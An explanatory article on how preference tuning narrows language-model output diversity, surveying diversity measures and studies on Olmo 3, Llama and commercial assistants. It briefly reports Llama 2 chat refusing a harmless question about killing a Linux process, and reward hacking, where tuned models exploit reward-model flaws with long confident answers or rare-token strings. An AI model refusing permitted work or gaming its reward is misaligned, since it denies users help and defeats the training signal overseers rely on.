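# Can preference fine-tuning keep output diversity without losing alignment gains?

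## How preference tuning works and how variety is measured

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. Together with a few related methods, it turns a program that continues text into an assistant, and some version of this process produced ChatGPT and the assistants that followed. A known side effect is that the model's answers become less varied. If a user asks a tuned model twice for a joke or for the best book of all time, the second answer tends to resemble the first. When variety falls sharply during this training, researchers call it diversity collapse or mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar answers to which the model gives high probability. Whether developers can avoid this collapse while keeping the benefits of tuning depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "variety" means, which is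 harder to define than it seems.

### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt $x$ the model defines a distribution over answers $y$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$.

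Pretraining fits this distribution to an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which is not yet much use as an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and gets back similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of an answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards the reproduction of text statistics while the user wants a task done. Developers cannot simply train on the user's goal, because for many tasks, such as writing a funny reply, nobody can express that goal as a formula.

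Post-training is everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training but only on prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used on the order of 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. In this stage, the model learns to imitate good answers but gets no separate signal for what makes one answer better than another.

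Preference tuning supplies that signal. A person, or another model, looks at two answers and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $\Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ is the first answer's lead in score, the probability that a judge picks it over the second is

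$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The score $r$ depends only on the prompt and a single answer, not on the other answers the model might have given, so the tenth copy of a good joke scores as high as the first.

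Next the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers. On its own, this term is largest when the model gives only the top-scoring answer. The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the tuned model's own answers, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. If the two models agree, the penalty is zero. If the reference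 model gave some answer 1% of the time and the tuned model gives it 50% of the time, each appearance of that answer contributes a value of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ to the average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the tuned model move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

Developers want the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people like. Push too hard on it and, as Lambert describes, the model drifts into long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, or into strings of rare tokens that happen to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Neither term measures variety. The penalty protects some of it indirectly, to the extent that the reference model had any. (The distribution that maximises this objective has an exact formula, where the argument that the objective itself narrows output begins.)

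Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. For each recorded pair, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the reference model's as the score. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference model grows faster than the rejected answer's.

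In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward model is replaced by an automatic check of whether the final answer matches or the program passes its tests. The model samples several attempts at each problem, training reinforces the correct ones, and the process repeats many times on the same problems. Because such a check is harder to fool than a learned score, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty at this stage.

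A finished assistant has usually been through all of this, often in several rounds. In 2026 recipes such as the one for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train more than ten specialist models and distil them into one. So comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot show that preference tuning in particular caused the difference. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) avoid this problem in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

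### What counts as an alignment gain

Alignment gains are the improvements that post-training brings in helpfulness, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests, each measured with its own kind of test.

Instruction following is the easiest to score because a program can check some instructions, such as a word limit. The IFEval benchmark uses instructions of this kind. For helpfulness, evaluators show two answers to a judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, and count how often each side wins. The gains can be very large. When Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare model summaries of news articles with reference summaries, the Olmo 3 base model won 26–48% of the time and the post-trained models won 83–95%. But judges have known biases, especially toward longer answers, and the AlpacaEval and WildBench benchmarks both correct for length.

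Evaluators usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A lower rate is safer, but the rate can't distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. Llama 2's chat model, for example, refused a harmless question about how to kill a Linux process, on the ground that harming processes or "any other living being" is unethical. Evaluators therefore need to include harmless requests in the test as well.

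### Measuring variety

The entropy of a probability distribution is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Its exponential is the effective number of outcomes. This is 4 for four equally likely answers, but only about 1.2 when one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each.

Sampling temperature changes entropy without retraining. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$, they have 94% and 6% at $T=0.5$, and 67% and 33% at $T=2$. Papers often use different sampling settings, so their results are hard to compare. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts that should draw varied answers, samples at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues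 use 0.6 and also exclude the least likely tokens.

There is a deeper trouble with entropy. Computed over strings of text, it counts every rewording as a new outcome. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for something to do on a rainy Sunday, and gets these:

- "Visit a museum." "You could spend the afternoon at the museum." "How about going to see some museum exhibits?" "Museums are perfect in wet weather." "Wander round your local museum." "Why not look at the museum's collections?"
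- "Bake a loaf of bread." "Try making bread from scratch." "Homemade bread would pass the time nicely." "Get some flour and yeast, then bake."

That is ten sentences and two suggestions.

The oldest measures are lexical and calculate the share of n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in the set that are distinct. The ten answers contain 51 two-word runs, and only "at the" occurs twice, so the score is 50/51, or 0.98 out of 1. Longer texts contain more distinct n-grams by chance, so researchers often adjust for length by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws out of the vocabulary. This adjustment changes almost nothing on texts this short, and the ten answers still score as highly varied.

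Semantic measures start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for each answer so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The simplest measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. The Vendi score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K\times K$ matrix of similarities among $K$ answers, divided by $K$. It gives the effective number of dissimilar answers, from 1 when all are identical to $K$ when they are entirely unrelated. Both measures usually use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out about their own results.

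Suppose an embedding gives two of the Sunday answers a similarity of 1 if they word the same suggestion differently, and 0.5 if they make different suggestions, since these still have a good deal in common as answers to the same question.

| Measure | Ten wordings of two suggestions | Ten different suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word runs, as a share | 0.98 | close to 1 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.27 | 0.50 |
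| Vendi score | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Distinct-10 | 2 | 10 |

The lexical measure barely separates the two columns. The semantic measures do separate them, but even ten quite different suggestions score only 5.3 out of a nominal maximum of 10, so a raw Vendi score needs something to compare it with. Lexical and semantic measures also conflict outside toy sentences. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the length-adjusted lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final reasoning model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

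Distinct-k, in the last row, comes from Zhang and colleagues and is the measure closest to what a user would notice. It counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. To automate this judgement, the team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. A program goes through the $k$ answers in turn, uses the classifier to compare each with a random member of every existing group, and starts a new group when none match. Distinct-k is the number of groups. The weak point is the classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 pairs held back for testing. That is accurate enough to rank models whose diversity differs widely, but less reliable for small differences.

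They also combine variety and quality in a utility score. The score is based on a hypothetical user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 after each one, and repeats earn no credit. If all ten Sunday answers were rated 8 out of 10 and the two different suggestions came up in the first two draws, the set would score about 3.2, compared with 8 for ten different suggestions of the same quality.

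For problems with a checkable answer, the common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Two models that are each right half the time on a single attempt can have very different pass@10 scores. If one always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, its pass@10 is still 50%. If the other has an even chance on every problem, its pass@10 is 99.9%. For this reason, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses pass@k with $k$ above 1 as a sign of diversity, alongside a direct count of the different answers given. But pass@k reflects accuracy as well as variety. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, every Olmo 3 model in the study by Karouzos and colleagues reached 94–97% at 16 attempts, including a base model that was right on 56% of single attempts and a reasoning model that was right on 93%.

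### Within a prompt, across prompts, across models

Everything so far concerns repeated answers to one prompt. A model may also be repetitive across prompts, using the same structure and stock phrases for unrelated requests, which can be detected with only one sample per prompt. A model can give varied answers to each prompt and still repeat itself across prompts. For example, it might write ten different poems about rain, then use the same ten structures for poems about grief.

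Variety across models is different from variety within one model. If every assistant recommends the museum, switching assistants does not help. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each open-ended query from each of 25 models and looked at the 50 most similar answers in the pool. If each model's answers had been distinct from the other models' answers, all 50 would have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

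How much that shows depends on the baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study used an easy baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same question share a subject, as the museum and the bread did in the example above, and they attribute much of the reported similarity to this. Some effect remains in their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection applies to any embedding measure, since all of them pick up a shared subject as well as a shared idea.

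Most of the proposed remedies act on a single model answering a single prompt, and for that case the problem has an exact form. Let $G$ be the set of good answers to a prompt, $B$ the bad ones, and $q$ the probability that the model's answer falls in $G$. With entropy taken over meanings, not wordings,

$$H(\pi) = h(q) + q\,H(\pi\mid G) + (1-q)\,H(\pi\mid B)$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of the split between good and bad. An alignment gain is a rise in $q$. As $q$ approaches 1 the first and last terms vanish, taking with them whatever variety lay in the bad answers, and only the spread among good answers is left. Nothing in the arithmetic forces that spread to shrink. Can a tuned model, then, spread its probability over many good answers while keeping bad ones rare?

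## Evidence that tuned models give narrower answers

Users noticed the narrowing before anyone had measured it properly. In 2022 a writer using the name Janus suggested that RLHF pulls a model towards one style or pattern of text whatever the prompt. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, mentions models that would not write unrhymed poetry, and ChatGPT became infamous for repeating the same handful of jokes. These reports were anecdotal and mostly concerned commercial models whose training outsiders could not inspect, so nobody could say which part of the training was responsible.

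### What RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares a model before and after RLHF. The team first used supervised training to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with accompanying summaries. They then trained a copy of that model with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human choices between summaries, so any difference between the two models comes from RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1.

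After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and embeddings. A third measure, in which a classifier checks whether one answer implies or contradicts another, showed no meaningful difference. In a collection of one summary from each of the 500 posts, RLHF also reduced variety, as Janus had suspected, but by much less.

In a further test, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised model's ordinary output. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the uniformity across posts, so the reinforcement learning itself must contribute.

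The training also brought gains. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model beat the supervised one on Reddit posts and on news articles, a type of text neither model had trained on. Among separate instruction-following models, RLHF had its largest advantage on multi-step requests unlike any in training.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models after RLHF, so their evidence of narrowing covers only summaries. They suspect that their measures, which were designed for answers about a sentence long, explain this result. They also tried a heavier KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point. Performance fell, as expected, but so did the variety of summaries for each post.

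Because the comparison started from a supervised model, it could not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety at every step of a controlled pipeline. They measured both how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token and how much its finished answers differ. Supervised fine-tuning and the reward-based step affected these two kinds of variety differently, so which step is responsible for the loss depends partly on which kind is measured. Other researchers have attributed repetitive stories to DPO and repetitive reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. Those studies used different training data as well as different methods, so it is hard to separate the effects of the data from those of the method.

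### Following one model family through each stage

Karouzos and colleagues got closer to an answer with Olmo 3, whose developers released three lineages grown from one 7-billion-parameter base model:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO came next, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
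- **Instruct** answers directly. Its developers took the Think model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on another 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources. DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
- **RL-Zero** goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six versions, which differ mainly in what the reward checks, such as mathematics or code.

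The team ran all 13 checkpoints, including the base model, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested political or moral questions. They usually gave each model 500 prompts per task and drew 16 answers to each prompt. They removed any written reasoning and measured only the final answers.

The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

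| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct both end up with a little over a third of the base model's variety, but they lose the rest at different stages. DPO removed 23% in Instruct and only 4% in Think, probably because Think had little left to lose by then. A researcher who studied only Think would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning caused the loss, while one who studied only Instruct would have attributed a good share of it to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, although the two lineages also differ in answer format and starting point.

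A model can also regain variety. Instruct was trained from the collapsed Think model, and its supervised stage restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distance between answers fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.12 after Think's supervised stage, then rose to 0.33 after Instruct's. DPO and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.12 again.

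By Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model contained about 3.4 effective modes on average, compared with about 1.8 for a finished model. For stories the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 for Think. Think's largest percentage losses, of 78–80%, were on one of the news-summary sets, TruthfulQA and the contested questions. The loss on the contested questions is the most worrying, since reasonable people disagree about the answers.

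Wording often became more varied, and not only in stories. On the contested questions, the length-adjusted lexical score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 in Think, while the answers converged in meaning. On GSM8K, however, the same score fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and it also fell on both tasks that ask for a program. According to the classifier that detects contradictions, Think's answers to contested questions still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a range of views or mere inconsistency.

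### Did the lost variety buy anything?

Quality sometimes clearly improved as answers became narrower. DPO cut the distance between Instruct's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.22 to 0.08, while their win rate against reference summaries rose from 20% to 95%. Finished models also beat the base model at story-writing more than 97% of the time, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

But the same DPO stage reduced the distance on algebra problems from 0.13 to 0.07 while single-attempt accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. On Reddit posts, it cut variety by a quarter while the win rate barely changed, going from 72% to 70%. If narrowing were simply a side effect of better answers, the answers should have improved in these cases too.

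Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost diversity came from the model making fewer mistakes. On six tasks with automatic checks, they separately measured the distance between correct answers. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model, and the last column gives their estimate of how much of the narrowing remains when only correct answers count.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Narrowing that is not error removal |
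|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.16 | 83% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 57–64% across the three mathematics sets |
| MATH, algebra | 0.15 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.06 | as above |
| MATH, geometry | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.09 | as above |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.12 → 0.09 | under 10% |

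The contrast between the two extremes, IFEval and HumanEval, is fairly clear. On IFEval, the base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its answers overall, and the tuned model lost more than half of that variety. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that didn't work. The MBPP result, in the middle of the table, is less certain because its averages suggest that more than 60% of the narrowing was genuine, well above the reported 38%. The evidence from HumanEval is also limited, because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even with 16 attempts each, so its correct programs can be compared on at most 23 problems.

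The team also compared the structure of working programs by parsing each one into a tree and measuring how much the trees differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On MBPP, the distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it hardly changed. So even for code, the range of good answers narrowed somewhat, at least on one of the two benchmarks. Most requests in ordinary use have no automatic check, so whether most of the variety lost there was also error is a separate argument.

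Variety among correct answers is useful when a system samples many answers and takes a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Much of that gap arose because Think already got most single attempts right and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between one of the RL-Zero models and Think with its reasoning switched off, which both scored about 49% on algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model's results worse because the most common answer was often a misconception.

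### Switching the reasoning off

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike only because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse comes from the model's weights, not from the reasoning format.

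Their detailed results are more mixed than that. The distance between the final model's answers changed by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks, but it rose substantially on the three summary tasks. For Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The win rate of those summaries dropped from 38% to 13%, so bad summaries may well account for much of the added variety. The test supports the team's conclusion for most tasks, but it does not rule out some effect of the reasoning format on summaries.

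### Keeping variety by changing little

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but most of them also kept its weaknesses. They scored 50–61% on GSM8K, close to the base model and far below Think, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. A model that changes little in training will also lose little variety, so these results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the usual gains and keep variety.

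One of the six, a version trained for longer on code, raised its single-attempt HumanEval score from under 2% to 67%, and its answers overall were slightly more varied than the base model's. Its correct programs, though, were less varied, with an embedding distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model.

The low sampling temperature also affects the comparison. The base model's answers were more varied at its recommended temperature of 1.0 than at the 0.6 used in the main comparison, which therefore probably understates how much variety there was to lose. The team did not rerun the tuned models at 1.0, which would presumably have made their answers more varied too. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold at other model sizes, since every Olmo model in the study has 7 billion parameters. The study also measured variety only with automatic metrics, so no human readers judged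 whether two answers really differed.

### Tasks that call for a spread of answers

A narrow set of answers is a fault when the user asks for a random number, though for most other prompts someone could argue that it is simply a good set. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) used tasks of this kind to test Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base model with Meta's instruct version and with three versions from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the full process.

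In one experiment, each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until 1,500 valid replies had been collected. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people tend to, and their distance from an even spread, by a standard measure, was roughly ten or more times that of the base models. The base models also favoured 7, but by a smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the problem.

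When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models looked much better, and at 70 billion parameters some spread their numbers more evenly than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats. A random run of ten most often contains three repeats, as did the base models' runs, while the tuned models most often produced none. A tuned model can evidently spread its answers when its earlier ones are in its context, even if the result is not random.

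Predictability can put a model at a disadvantage in games. The models played rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek in which the model picks a hiding place. Their opponent was a program that could read their probabilities and always chose the best reply for that round. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
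|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The losses build up over the training stages, and a substantial part comes at DPO, much as in the Olmo Instruct lineage. Tülu 3's supervised data also came from many sources. In these games an even spread is the correct strategy, and the base models were closer to it, so the variety lost here was not error. The test was harsh, since few real opponents can see a model's probabilities.

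Their poetry experiment is closer to ordinary use but much smaller. People compared four-line poems from the base model and two tuned models on four everyday topics, such as coffee and sleep, with five poems per model on each topic. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but never the most pleasant one, and people's favourite was a base-model poem on only one topic. Across the poems, people's preferences were correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08). If the preferences that developers collect for tuning are similar, training on them would do little to encourage originality.

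### Commercial assistants

Companies rarely release the base models behind their commercial assistants, so researchers usually can't compare a model's answers before and after tuning. They can instead compare a finished assistant's answers with each other and with those of other assistants, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues did in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had made to a chatbot, and tested models on 100 of them. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

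Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to allow more variety, at a temperature of 2, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the within-model result on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with an average similarity of 0.805. To measure how much a shared subject inflates such scores, they compared pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. They found that 20–32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject explains only part of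 their similarity.

The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to fall into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, while many other images appeared rarely. Weaving was therefore not a second major cluster, but the answers still showed little variety. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers on other topics should vary more.

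Nobody yet knows how people would respond to the same request. Comparing time to a river is very old, and many human writers might well do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues started collecting human answers for comparison but abandoned them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether better prompts could restore the missing variety. One prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The team did not check whether the answers remained good.

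Reward models may contribute to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. Agreement dropped markedly among answers that people had rated about equally good. The team takes this as a sign that reward models score some answers higher than others that people consider equally good, which would push training towards one acceptable answer at the expense of others. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because any two sets of scores correlate less well when the items are of similar quality.

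*Epistemic diversity and knowledge collapse in large language models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models with a basic web search and found that the models offered less variety than the search did. The result does not isolate the effect of tuning, and a single model starts at a disadvantage because a search gathers pages by many authors. However, the comparison is relevant for someone who has replaced the search engine with an assistant.

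## The view that most of the lost variety was error

A base model's answers look varied partly because many of them are bad. If a user asks for something to do on a rainy Sunday, the model may suggest a museum, but it may also add more questions about weekends, drift into a story or produce part of a web page. These failures rarely resemble one another, so they raise any diversity score that ignores quality. Preference tuning removes most of them, so the score drops. On this view the drop does no harm, because users didn't want those answers.

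On this view, tuning does not change the spread among good answers, which is $H(\pi\mid G)$ in the entropy formula given earlier. Olmo 3's results on HumanEval fit this view well, because nearly all the lost variety was in broken programs.

### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value without quality, since random tokens would beat any model on diversity alone. Their alternative is effective semantic diversity, the number of different answers among those that meet a quality threshold, divided by the number sampled:

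$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{\big|\{S(y_k) : V(y_k)=1\}\big|}{K}$$

Here $V(y)$ is 1 if an answer is good enough and 0 otherwise, $S(y)$ is its meaning, and the bars denote the number of distinct meanings. A bad answer adds nothing to the count but still uses up one of the $K$ samples.

The team applied this mainly to programs, because a computer can check both their quality and their meaning without another language model. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and deleted the task from each, leaving only a description of the input, an example and an empty function. One prompt supplies lists of four real numbers, and the model can write any function that processes them. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if their outputs match on all the test inputs, so renaming variables or replacing a loop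 with recursion doesn't count as diversity.

Stories have no such check. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1-mini rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity, and the team scaled both ratings to between 0 and 1. A pair's score is its two quality ratings multiplied together, then multiplied by one minus the similarity.

Shypula and colleagues compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, mostly following the Tülu recipes. They tested each family at 7 or 8 billion parameters and at 70 billion. They drew 32 answers to each prompt and repeated the programming experiments with three styles of prompt.

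The table gives each difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large. "Preference-tuned" covers both DPO and reinforcement learning.

| Change | Programs, ignoring quality | Programs, effective diversity | Stories, ignoring quality | Stories, effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to supervised | −0.42 | +1.36 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
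| Base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Supervised to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Every difference changes sign when the comparison accounts for quality. For programs, the advantage over supervised models came mainly from reinforcement learning (+2.49), while the gain from DPO alone (+0.39) could easily be due to chance.

Preference-tuned models came out ahead because they produced many more valid programs. Among the valid programs alone, they had more duplicates than the supervised models, with an effect of −1.31 overall and −3.12 for reinforcement learning.

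An invented example shows how both results can hold. Two models each answer the rainy Sunday question 20 times. The varied model gives 4 usable suggestions, all different, and 16 unrelated failures. The narrow model gives 18 usable suggestions and 2 failures, but the 18 cover only 7 activities, suggested 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times.

| | Varied, mostly poor | Narrower, mostly good |
|---|---|---|
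| Different answers of any quality | 20 | 9 |
| Good answers | 4 | 18 |
| Different good answers | 4 | 7 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Pairs of good answers that differ | 100% | 84% |

A user who will read 20 answers is better off with the narrow model, but the ranking depends on that number. If the narrow model can produce only ten good suggestions, drawing more samples will not add to them. The varied model, if it rarely repeats itself, would pass ten after about 50 samples and reach about 20 after 100. Someone with a program that can discard bad answers with little computation might well prefer the varied model. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 samples per prompt. At that number, models as small as 500 million parameters often produced the most distinct valid programs per parameter, but the team leaves open whether some models run out of new programs sooner than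 others.

Their quality thresholds also deserve some caution. A program that returns the same number for every input is valid, so the count includes programs nobody would want. For stories, better writing can hide a large loss of variety. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product of two stories' qualities rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so the stories could lose two thirds of their dissimilarity without lowering the score.

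### Several views in one answer

Tuned models also write much longer answers, and Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that some of the missing variety has moved inside them. Asked five times about a contested question, a base model might answer yes three times and no twice. A tuned model might set out both cases every time. Its five answers are nearly identical, yet a user who reads only one of them learns more. In the terms that Lake and colleagues use, variety from one answer to the next is distributional pluralism, and variety within a single answer is Overton pluralism. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.)

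They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short contested questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.2 to 4.8 on the contested questions and from 3.1 to 4.9 on the open ones. The chat model's answers were also more alike. The share of word stems that two answers had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the contested questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open ones. Some of this increase may come from length alone, since longer answers to the same question tend to share more words. On the contested questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's.

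To test whether tuning had suppressed anything useful, the team looked for base-model answers that were helpful and also contained information missing from the chat model's answer. They compared five base answers with each chat answer on the open questions, and GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. Helpful base answers mostly repeated information in the chat answer, while those with new content tended to be unhelpful.

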